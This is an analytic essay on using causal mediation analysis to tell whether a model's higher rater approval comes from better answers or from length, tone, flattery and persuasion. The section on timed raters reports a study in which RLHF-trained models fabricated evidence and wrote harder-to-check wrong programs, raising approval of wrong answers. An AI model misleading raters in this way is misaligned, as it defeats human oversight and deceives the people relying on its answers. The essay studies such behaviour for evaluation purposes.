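An editor could shorten a response by 200 words by removing repetition, deleting a step of the argument, or dropping a warning at the end, and raters would probably react differently to each. Mediation analysis assumes that this choice doesn't matter. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) states the assumption as consistency, meaning that a case's observed outcome is the one it would have had if someone had set its treatment and mediator to the values they already have. Under this assumption, a response that happens to be 200 words long gets the same approval it would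 have received if someone had set its length to 200 words.

Style-adjusted leaderboards don't change any text, so their coefficients can be estimated without specifying an edit. The coefficients average over all the ways in which long and short responses happened to differ, and that average may not match the effect of any edit a developer would make.

Experimenters commonly assign a response's length by stating it in the instructions. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the right length is undefined for many prompts. A request for information about a tennis player, for example, could call for a few sentences or several pages. The study therefore adds a word limit to each prompt and counts any response that exceeds it as a loss. This makes the comparison clearer, but it also makes keeping to the limit part of the task. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of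 802 instructions, so assigning a length doesn't guarantee that the model will write to it.

*JudgmentBench* also regenerated some outputs to a target length, so that raters could judge pairs in which the relationship between length and quality had changed. Because the new outputs might differ in quality as well as length, the paper doesn't claim to have isolated a length bias. The Korean study assigned targets of 100, 200, 400 and 800 characters and compared responses by assigned length rather than actual length. Assigned length reproduced most of the gap in disclosures. The study concludes that length is sufficient to produce that much of the gap, but that this doesn't prove the original training worked through length.

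An evaluator can partly test this assumption by shortening the same responses in several ways. If approval changes by about the same amount each time, the evaluator can reasonably treat length as the mediator. If the change depends on what the editor removed, the evaluator needs a narrower mediator, such as repetition or the number of reasoning steps.

### The right form of equation

Arena's equation assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of winning for every prompt, voter and pair of models. This does not hold for length in the French data, where a standard increase in relative length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were short, but only 6.3% when they were already long. A single coefficient will therefore subtract too little from a model that gains votes by expanding brief answers, and too much from one that makes long answers longer.

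Style preferences also vary by prompt and by user. Fradkin and colleagues scored prompts by the kind of response that tends to win on them. A one-standard-deviation change in one of these scores raised the win rate of a longer response from 60% to 66%. About 9% of users preferred shorter responses. The average user slightly favoured tables, but an estimated 42% of users preferred the same response without one.

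The choice of style features also affects the results, because they tend to occur together. When Zilinskas and colleagues considered bold text alone, a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% when they added other formatting and to 11% when they added length and language. The full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. They also tested whether formatting features reinforced each other, for example whether bold text helped more in responses with headers, and found no convincing case among ten pairs.

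Analysts can partly test the equation's form by adding nonlinear terms and interactions and checking whether it then predicts unseen votes better. They can't test it where they have no data, so the choice of equation matters more when short or long responses are scarce.

It is often hard to tell whether an adjusted score reflects a real improvement or a wrong equation. In *RSI Arena*, agents received people's votes on their first models and then trained new versions. One model's median response grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-adjusted rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below it. The longer responses may have contained much more that voters wanted, or the adjustment's length term may have removed too little of the reward for length.

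### Independence between two worlds

Natural effects require an assumption called cross-world independence, which controlled effects don't. The mediation formula relied on it to estimate the approval of hybrid responses. For length, the assumption is that the length of the old model's response to a prompt is unrelated to how raters would react to a response of a given length from the new model. It is called "cross-world" because it links what would happen under the old model to what would happen under the new one. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial of the standard independence assumptions.

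Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2012), in *Experimental Identification of Causal Mechanisms*, give a numerical example of what can go wrong. Applied to length, it describes four kinds of prompt:

| Share of prompts | Old model writes | New model writes | Raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | short | long | only a short response |
| 30% | short | short | only a long response |
| 10% | long | short | only a short response |
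| 30% | long | long | only a long response |

The new model writes long responses on 60% of prompts, up from 40%. This change lowered approval by 20 points because the new model mostly added length where people wanted a short response. The old model's lengths suited the raters on the first and last kinds of prompt, or 60% of the total, while the new model's suit them only on the last two kinds, or 40%. The mediation formula would instead give a 4-point rise. In an experiment that assigned lengths at random, raters would approve 60% of long responses and 40% of short ones, and the formula multiplies that 20-point difference by the 0.2 increase in the share of long responses.

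The controlled effects in this example are correct. If every response were long instead of short, approval would rise by 20 points. The mistake comes from combining that average effect with the average change in length, without knowing which prompts changed.

Here the type of prompt influences both the length and the reaction to it, so recording the type would solve the problem. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show that the assumption can fail even when there is no recanting witness, meaning a common cause of the mediator and the outcome that is itself affected by the treatment.

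Steen and Vansteelandt say that no study design can verify cross-world assumptions. Language models are a partial exception, because paired runs would show which row of the table each prompt belongs to, except for the rater's preference. The evaluator could then randomly assign lengths to the new model's responses within each group and check whether raters' reactions differ between groups.

This resembles Imai and colleagues' crossover design, in which a researcher records the mediator under one treatment, then switches the treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. The design requires that the manipulation of the mediator have no direct effect on the outcome and that the first round not influence the second. Using different raters for the two rounds would meet the second requirement. The first requirement raises the problem of the well-defined edit again.

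The exception covers mediators that are properties of the text, such as length or correctness, but not what a rater believes after reading. Someone who has read the old model's response can't read the new one as if for the first time, so an evaluator can't observe both beliefs in the same rater. Cross-world independence therefore remains as hard to check for a pathway through belief as it is in medicine.

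Splitting the treatment into parts, as in the expanded diagram for path-specific effects, avoids the need for two worlds. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, call the results separable effects when one part acts on the mediator and the other directly on the outcome. A trial with four groups, one for each combination of the parts, could in principle check the assumptions. For length, a developer would have to build one model with the old version's length habits and the new version's other behaviour, and another with the reverse. Training or instructions might achieve this approximately, but it would be hard to show that nothing else had changed.

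### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

Analysts who doubt an assumption can report how the conclusion changes as they relax it. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas do a simple version of this by publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A large difference shows that a model's position depends on the treatment of style, but it doesn't show which ranking is better.

Sensitivity analysis asks how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Suppose a new model leads an old one by 0.20 in log-odds, or a win rate of 55%, and its responses are one standard deviation longer. Subtracting Arena's length coefficient of 0.249 turns the lead into a deficit of about 0.05, so the old model ranks higher. Now suppose a share k of the coefficient reflects better content that tends to accompany length. The remaining lead is

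```
0.20 − 0.249 · (1 − k)
```

This is positive when k is above about 0.2, so the old model's advantage disappears if more than about a fifth of the apparent effect of length is really an effect of quality. Step-by-step reasoning alone could plausibly account for that much, so the reversal isn't very secure. A reversal that held until k reached 0.9 would be more convincing. As Imai and colleagues warn, sensitivity analysis doesn't solve the underlying problem, because it shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result, but not whether one exists.

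Bounds give the full range of effects that the data allow. Take the earlier pair of models whose accuracy rose from 50% to 60% and whose approval rose from 60% to 78%. With all the assumptions, correctness contributed 3 points when measured at the new model's approval rates. Imai and colleagues present limits, derived by Sjölander, that assume only random assignment of the treatment. Write p(a, q | m) for the share of model m's responses that have approval a and correctness q, each of which is 0 or 1. Then the indirect effect is at least the largest of

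```
− p(0,0|1) − p(0,1|1)                    = −0.22
− p(0,1|1) − p(0,1|0) − p(1,1|0)         = −0.56
− p(0,0|0) − p(0,0|1) − p(1,0|0)         = −0.66
```

and at most the smallest of

```
  p(1,0|1) + p(1,1|1)                    = 0.78
  p(0,1|0) + p(1,1|0) + p(1,1|1)         = 1.04
  p(0,0|0) + p(1,0|0) + p(1,0|1)         = 0.74
```

The improvement in correctness could therefore have lowered approval by up to 22 points or raised it by up to 74. This range always includes zero, because the lower limit is a sum of shares counted as negative and the upper limit is a sum of shares counted as positive. So a single experiment that randomises only the model can't show whether an indirect effect is positive or negative, however many votes it collects.

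Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but not always by enough. Suppose that experiments have established that raters would approve 90% of the new model's responses if all were correct and 60% if all were wrong, so that only cross-world independence is in doubt. Breum and colleagues discuss bounds for this case, which follow from how far two groups can overlap:

1. The old model is right on 50% of prompts, and raters would approve a correct response from the new model on 90%. These groups share between 40% and 50% of all prompts.
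2. The old model is wrong on 50% of prompts, and raters would approve a wrong response from the new model on 60%. These groups share between 10% and 50%.
3. The hybrid response therefore has an average approval of between 50% and 100%. Subtracting this from the new model's 78% gives an indirect effect of between −22 and +28 points.

The upper limit has fallen from 74 points to 28, but the sign is still unknown. Breum and colleagues prove that switching from natural to separable effects leaves the bounds unchanged if researchers have randomised only the treatment.

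Paired runs can reduce the range much further. On any prompt where both models are right or both are wrong, giving the new response the old model's correctness changes nothing, so its approval is known. Approval is uncertain only on prompts where one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose the new model corrects the old one's mistakes on 10% of prompts, makes no new mistakes, and wins approval for 90% of the corrected answers. If those answers had been wrong, their approval could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. Correctness therefore contributed between 0.1 × (90 − 100) = −1 point and 0.1 × (90 − 0) = 9 points. If raters never prefer a wrong answer to an otherwise identical correct one, the range is 0 to 9.

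The range grows when the models disagree more often. If the new model corrects 15% of the old model's answers and gets wrong another 5% that the old model got right, with approval of 90% and 60% on those two groups, correctness contributed between −3.5 and 16.5 points. Neither calculation assumes cross-world independence or uses a regression, but both require an accurate record of which answers are correct.

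## Measuring task quality independently of the rater

To tell better work from better persuasion, an evaluator needs a measure of task quality that doesn't depend on the rater's verdict. In the worked example with known answers, approval rose from 60% to 78%, and better accuracy accounted for 3 or 4 of the 18 points. Suppose the evaluator had no answer key and counted every approved response as correct, including any that won approval through fabricated citations. Accuracy would then also appear to rise from 60% to 78%, and the evaluator using the mediation formula would attribute all 18 points to correctness.

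Task quality has to be measured against a standard that persuasive writing can't easily influence. A second rater of the same kind doesn't provide one, because someone with the same few minutes and the same misconceptions will tend to approve the same wrong answers.

### Where the standard can come from

Answer keys are the cleanest option because the right answer is fixed before the model responds, and nothing in the response can change it. But a key works only for questions with a settled answer, and scoring covers only the answer, so a model that guesses correctly and invents a justification gets full marks.

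Hidden tests similarly check code by running it on inputs the rater hasn't seen. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced a large set of programming problems, scores programs in two ways. Strict accuracy counts only programs that pass every test, while the test case average credits the share of tests passed, so it captures smaller improvements.

Tests can also accept wrong programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system for programming contests, found many such false positives in the APPS dataset. For its own dataset, adding tests and dropping problems that the tests covered poorly cut the estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%, although some programs that were too slow still passed.

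Essays and medical advice rarely come with an answer key or a test suite. Experts with plenty of time can judge them, but having experts check every response is too expensive. Confident prose can sway experts as well as raters, so it is safer to have experts work out the answer themselves, or look up each citation, than to ask whether the response convinces them.

Later outcomes, such as whether a program still runs after a year, may be closer to what the user wanted, but they take time to observe and depend on many things besides the response. They are also subject to selection bias. People seldom use a program they have rejected, so the evaluator would mostly see outcomes for responses that had already won approval.

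Other language models are the cheapest judges and can grade almost any kind of response, but they are the least independent of the five standards. Like AlpacaEval's judge, they may be biased towards long responses. Developers also usually train them partly on human approval, so they can have the same weaknesses as the raters.

### Timed raters on questions with known answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares approval with correctness most directly. The researchers trained small models with RLHF and had people judge responses from before and after training, using tasks where the researchers could check the answers.

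The first task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The second task was APPS, where a program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

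They ran three versions of the training:

- On QuALITY, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments.
- Also on QuALITY, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- On APPS, a program earned reward by passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so this reward stood in for a human verdict.

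The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The raters judged responses to 250 questions per dataset without knowing which model had written them. They earned more for correct judgements, and nobody saw the same question twice. A response counted as approved if the rater's stated confidence in it was above 50%.

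Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three versions, but approval rose in all of them:

| | Approval gain | Raters' error rate | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The paper's headline figures for false approvals, increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points, are from the first and third rows.

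These results also show which answers supplied the extra approval. A rater can make a mistake by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one, so

```
share of responses both wrong and approved   = (approval + error rate − accuracy) / 2
share of responses both correct and approved = (approval − error rate + accuracy) / 2
```

If accuracy did not change, the task-specific reward raised approved wrong answers by (6.0 + 15.6) / 2 = 10.8 points and lowered approved correct answers by 4.8. The general reward raised approved wrong answers by 8.4 points and approved correct answers by 1.0. On APPS, practically all of the gain in approval came from wrong programs. If accuracy instead rose by one point, the estimated change would be half a point lower for approved wrong answers and half a point higher for approved correct ones, which would barely affect the comparison.

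In the mediation formula, the indirect effect through correctness was close to zero, and the direct effect made up nearly all of the total effect. The last column of the table approximates a controlled direct effect for wrong answers, because Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both models got wrong. The approximation is especially close on QuALITY, where each question has two options, so both models must have chosen the same wrong one and only their arguments differed. It is weaker for programming, because two failing programs may contain mistakes of very different sizes.

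This direct effect could include legitimate influences, but the raters' explanations suggest that much of it was manipulative under the trickery criterion. Both QuALITY models made up evidence, but raters found the trained model's more convincing. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, while the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. On APPS, the trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first. One of its wrong programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its rater caught it on the first try.

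On APPS, raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so careless rating doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the version, so a few gullible raters don't explain it either.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had raters judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy went up, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. On QuALITY, the training didn't improve the explanations, and many raters chose "unsure". Better answers therefore earned little extra approval when the model didn't also learn to explain them.

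### Stories that the model could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this study but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). When they reran the QuALITY training with the original code, the model learned to answer with the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced this to the code that prepared the model's input, which cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of a typical story's length. They asked GPT-4o whether the truncated text was enough to answer each question, and in about 86–88% of cases it wasn't. That estimate relies on a model's judgement, but GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full story.

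The reward model had even less information, since it received the question, the two options and the argument but no part of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, with an early dip while the model learned the answer format. The reward model's score now rose along with accuracy.

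Because they had changed several things at once, they ran a further test with the new model and the new prompts but without the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that access to the story produced most of the improvement. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen as reward rose, but in this test it did not. So the missing stories can't fully explain that decline, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new prompts.

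The re-examination has two larger gaps, because it repaired only one of the three versions and included no human raters. Nobody knows whether people would have approved more of the repaired model's wrong answers, or how much the extra correct answers would have raised approval. Chandna and colleagues also found a milder problem in the APPS code, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the APPS version, although its result is the stronger part of the original evidence.

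The original team replied that the restrictions were deliberate. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long document, so a reward model that can't see the story imitates realistic supervision. They also said that shortened inputs are common in training software and that many companies lack the computing power for long ones. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

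The reply about time pressure is only partly convincing. The human raters in the study had only three minutes with the passage, but the reward model had no access to it at all. Chandna and colleagues add that the paper never mentioned these restrictions, and that judges in the earlier work it cites had other information to help them. They doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive to mislead is in ordinary RLHF, though they don't dispute that training on human approval creates one.

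The restrictions' effect on the quality pathway matters more for dividing an approval gain than whether they were intentional. If training can't change accuracy, the indirect effect through correctness is zero however much raters value correct answers, so the other pathways must account for the whole gain. Suppose raters approve correct answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The original run's flat accuracy would then contribute nothing, while a rise from 49% to 72% would contribute 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 points.

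The policy had some room to become more accurate in the original study, since training directly on correctness did raise accuracy. But on QuALITY the reward model gave it little incentive to do so. The raters' verdicts are still good evidence that RLHF can win approval for wrong answers under these conditions, but poor evidence of how much of an approval gain comes from such answers when a model can read its source material.

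### How labelling errors shrink the quality share

Even a study with full stories would depend on accurate marking. Return to the worked example, where accuracy rose from 50% to 60% and correctness contributed 4 of the 18 points at the old model's approval rates. Now suppose the evaluator's labels are wrong 20% of the time, at random. Two things change:

1. The old model still appears to be right 50% of the time, because its errors in each direction cancel out. The new model appears to be right 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of the time. The apparent rise in accuracy is 6 points instead of 10.
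2. Answers labelled "correct" now include some wrong ones, and the reverse. The old model's approval rate is therefore 72% for answers labelled correct and 48% for answers labelled wrong, a gap of 24 points instead of 40.

The estimated gain through correctness is 0.06 × 24 = 1.4 points, or 8% of the total gain instead of 22%. Each factor shrinks to 60% of its true size, so their product shrinks to 36%. The total effect is still 18 points because the labels don't affect anyone's approval, so the missing 2.6 points are counted in the direct effect. An analyst who treats the direct effect as manipulation would report 16.6 points of it instead of 14, only because of bad marking.

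Other kinds of error have different consequences:

| Errors in the quality label | Apparent rise in accuracy | Part through correctness | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 4.0 points | 22% |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 8 points | 2.6 points | 14% |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 6 points | 1.4 points | 8% |
| Accepts 30% of both models' wrong answers | 7 points | 2.2 points | 12% |
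| Accepts 10% of the old model's wrong answers and 40% of the new model's | 21 points | 7.6 points | 42% |

The fourth row resembles a test suite with poor coverage. The last row resembles a judge that the new model's more persuasive writing can fool. The bias in that row is in the opposite direction, because the judge mistakes persuasion for quality.

*Misclassification of the mediator matters when estimating indirect effects* (Blakely, McKenzie and Carter, 2013) demonstrates the first kind of bias in simulated epidemiological studies with a yes-or-no mediator. In one case, the mediator truly explained 52% of an association, but the apparent share fell to 9% when the measurement correctly identified only 70% of those with the mediator and 70% of those without it. Errors in recording the treatment usually distorted the share much less. A developer always knows which model wrote a response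 (the treatment), so the quality labels (the mediator) deserve most of the checking effort.

Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator*, review similar results. If errors in classifying the mediator are unrelated to the other variables, the estimated natural direct effect is too large and the estimated indirect effect is too small. If the error rate depends on the treatment or the outcome, the bias can go in unexpected directions.

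### What repeated labels and validation samples can repair

A majority vote reduces errors when they are independent. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of five about 6%. In the worked example, the estimated part through correctness rises from 1.4 points with one label to 2.5 with three and 3.1 with five. Adding labels doesn't correct shared mistakes. If every marker believes that antibiotics cure flu, or every run of a judge model favours long answers, the majority will be wrong too.

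A validation sample deals with shared mistakes by comparing the cheap label with a better one on some of the responses. The evaluator uses it to estimate sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the cheap label accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening tests in 1978:

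```
true accuracy = (labelled accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

For the new model with 20% random errors, this gives (0.56 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60, which is the correct 60%.

Mediation analysis also needs the approval rates of truly correct and truly wrong answers. The evaluator can get these by applying the same formula to the approved responses alone. Of the old model's approved responses, 60% are labeled "correct", which the formula corrects to 66.7%. Since raters approved 60% of all responses, 40% of all responses were both approved and correct. Dividing by the true accuracy of 50% recovers the 80% approval rate for correct answers. This works only if, among answers of equal correctness, the label's errors are unrelated to approval. That condition fails if the judge is biased toward the same prose as the raters.

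The human-labelled sample has to be reasonably large. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% and accepts 30% of responses. Even with unlimited judge labels, a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled examples. An interval that wide would be of little use for detecting the 10-point rise in accuracy in the worked example. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of whichever type of answer, correct or wrong, adds more to the uncertainty.

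Estimating a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

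The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. The score was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this score, so when the score is small, any mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points.

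Prediction-powered inference did best in Fiedler's comparison. It starts with the average human label in the validation sample, then adds the difference between the judge's average on all responses and its average on the sample. A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. In the biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler concludes that people should not put much trust in any estimate from such a poor judge, and recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model.

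For an approval gain, separate human-labeled samples for the old and new models are close to essential, because a change in persuasiveness could alter a judge's error rate. Even small samples can help. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an artificial example in which a judge rewards length and one of two conditions produces shorter text. The judge agreed closely with human labels overall, but 15 human labels per condition, made without knowing which condition each text came from, changed the conclusion from no measurable effect to a benefit from the shorter text. A subtler difference would need more labels.

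Hochstedler Webb and Wells describe a method that needs no better labels. It estimates the label's error rates along with the effects, using other measured variables that affect how often the label is wrong. The method requires that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 and that the chosen equations are right. Evaluators of language models can usually obtain some expert labels, which depend less on such assumptions.

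Even with perfect correctness labels, the direct effect on approval still includes the benefit of clearer explanations, so an evaluator who suspects manipulation has to measure manipulation separately. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) counts four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, well above the rate before training, and all four kinds became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. The counts don't measure how much of the approval came from the misleading language. Measuring that would require changing the language while keeping the rest of the response the same.

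## Isolating flattery and tone by editing responses

An evaluator who suspects that flattery raised a model's approval can remove the flattery and show the edited response to other raters. Experiments like this use random assignment in place of some of the assumptions behind the mediation formula. But they depend on the quality of the edit, because a rewrite meant to change only a response's tone can also change its content.

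In this section, a response's substance is its claims, reasons and conclusion, and its tone is its manner, including warmth, praise and confidence. A hybrid response combines one model's substance with another's tone. Flattery can be part of either. An editor can usually delete unearned praise without changing the answer, but not unearned agreement, which is part of the answer.

### Assigning the mediator at random

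An ordinary comparison randomises only which model's response a rater sees, so even the direction of an indirect effect remains unknown. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) describes designs that also intervene on the mediator.

In their parallel design, one group of raters would judge the models' ordinary responses. A second group would judge responses for which the evaluator had drawn both the model and the tone at random. The first group gives the total effect, and the second gives the controlled direct effect of the model in each tone. A subtraction then gives the part that runs through tone:

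```
part through tone = total effect − average controlled direct effect
```

As before, the subtraction fails if the model and the tone interact, and here they must not interact on any prompt, not just on average. Imai and colleagues construct a case where it fails, which can be adapted to warm and plain responses. On half of the prompts, the new model is warm and the old one plain, and raters approve the new model's answer only if it is warm and the old model's only if it is plain. On the other half, both the models' tones and the raters' preferences are reversed. Raters approve every unedited response, so the total effect is zero. When the evaluator assigns tones at random, each model gets 50% approval in either tone, so the direct effect is also zero and no interaction is visible. The formula therefore estimates that tone has no effect. But putting the new model's answers in the old model's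 tone would cut their approval from 100% to 0%.

The crossover design doesn't need this condition, because it holds the mediator at the value it actually took in each case. The closest precedent for a hybrid response is a hiring study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented CVs under typically white or typically Black names. The CVs with white names received more calls for interview. Because the researchers chose the qualifications, they measured a controlled direct effect. The racial gap was wider for better-qualified applicants, so different qualifications would have produced a different estimate.

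Imai and colleagues suggest taking the real CVs of Black applicants and changing only the names. Each CV then keeps its owner's qualifications, and comparing the two versions gives a natural direct effect. Sending the versions to different employers stops the first from influencing the reaction to the second.

Text suits this design well. Both models can answer the same prompt, so the editor has the old model's tone on the page to copy, and different raters can judge the different versions. Write T(m) for the tone that model m uses on a prompt, and A(m, t) for the approval of model m's substance in tone t. Then tone contributes

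```
E[ A(1, T(1)) ] − E[ A(1, T(0)) ]     with the new model's substance
E[ A(0, T(1)) ] − E[ A(0, T(0)) ]     with the old model's substance
```

An evaluator can put every response in these formulas in front of raters, so the calculation doesn't assume cross-world independence.

Editing responses still assumes consistency, which fails if raters notice the editing and react to it. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment that used magnetic pulses to alter activity in one brain region. Every participant wore the same apparatus, so nobody knew who was receiving the pulses. The equivalent for text is to rewrite every response, including those whose tone should stay the same.

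An editor can't set a rater's beliefs this way. For mediators like these, Imai and colleagues propose encouragement designs, which influence the mediator without fixing its value. One of their examples is a study of whether news stories about immigration change opinions by making readers anxious. Researchers can't assign a level of anxiety, but they could ask randomly chosen participants to write about something that once made them anxious.

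The evaluator might offer randomly chosen raters a short fact-check of the response's central claim. The results would apply only to raters who changed their minds because of the offer. The method assumes that the offer affects approval only by changing raters' belief in the claim, which would be false if seeing a fact-check made the response look suspect. It also assumes that the offer never moves anyone's belief away from what the fact-check supports, which would be false if some raters believed the claim more strongly after being corrected.

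Even when both conditions hold, the parallel version of the design gives only a range for the effect. The crossover version can give a single figure if the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no. In a simulation based on the immigration study, encouragement could move 73% of the people who had seen the most negative story but only 39% of the others, so the result may describe a minority of raters.

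### Splitting the change of model into parts

Another approach estimates separable effects by splitting the treatment into parts instead of intervening on a mediator. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* illustrates this with a trial of quitting smoking. Cigarettes deliver nicotine together with other toxins. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins don't affect blood pressure. The direct effect of smoking on heart attacks is then the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes compared with not smoking.

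Nobody in the trial smoked nicotine-free cigarettes, so researchers have to infer the result from smokers and ex-smokers. The inference is valid only if two conditions hold. For a given exposure to nicotine, blood pressure must not depend on the other toxins. Among people with the same blood pressure and the same exposure to the other toxins, heart attacks must not depend on nicotine. Testing these conditions would take a trial with all four combinations of nicotine and other toxins.

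A developer can already produce the equivalent of the nicotine-free cigarette. The change of model becomes two switches, one for substance and one for tone. Suppose the four combinations win these invented approval rates:

| | Old tone | New tone |
|---|---|---|
| Old substance | 62% | 67% |
| New substance | 69% | 73% |

Changing both tone and substance adds 11 points. Tone contributes 5 points with the old substance and 4 with the new. Substance contributes 7 points in the old tone and 6 in the new. As with correctness in the earlier example, the figures differ because the two parts interact. Here, though, the evaluator has observed all four cells and doesn't have to infer any.

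Separable effects can be defined without saying what it would mean to set tone to a particular value, which helps because tone has no natural unit. The evaluator only has to specify exactly what the editor does. The evaluator must still choose how to divide the response into tone and substance, and that choice changes what the effects measure. For example, an evaluator who counts headings as tone will attribute some approval to tone that another evaluator would attribute to substance.

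Part of the change in approval may come from neither substance nor tone. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* describes a way to check for this. In the smoking example, the check would compare ordinary smokers with people who received nicotine and the other toxins as separate components. If their outcomes differed, cigarettes would contain something else that affects the outcome. For text, the evaluator would compare approval of the new model's own responses with approval of versions reassembled from their substance and tone. A difference could come from layout, length, or the editing itself.

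### When an edit changes more than the tone

Language models are the cheapest way to edit responses, but they rarely change just one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews to change a single attribute, and it also corrected spelling mistakes, although it was told to change nothing else.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice and ignore the original. Suppose that flattery is worth 3 points of approval and that the editor's incidental polish is worth 2. A flattering response starts at 70%:

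1. The editor removes the flattery and polishes the text, so approval becomes 70 − 3 + 2 = 69%. Compared with the original, flattery seems to be worth only 1 point.
2. The editor puts the flattery back. The text is already polished, so approval becomes 69 + 3 = 72%.
3. The difference between the two rewrites is 72 − 69 = 3 points, which is the true value.

A single rewrite errs in the other direction when it starts from a plain response, because adding flattery also adds polish and seems to be worth 5 points. For a response y, the double-rewrite estimates are

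```
if y is flattering:   score( add( remove(y) ) ) − score( remove(y) )
if y is plain:        score( add(y) ) − score( remove( add(y) ) )
```

The two lines can have different averages because the first removes flattery from responses where a model chose to use it, while the second adds flattery to responses where the model didn't. To explain an approval gain, the evaluator mainly needs the first line, applied to responses in which the new model flatters and the old one doesn't.

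Reber and colleagues tested the method on an effect that should be zero: whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score. They added spelling mistakes to reviews that began with a vowel. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also fixed the spelling and raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that it had no effect. As the researchers misspelled more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

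In several leading reward models, simply comparing longer responses with shorter ones gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that a judge mostly rewarded the extra content of longer responses.

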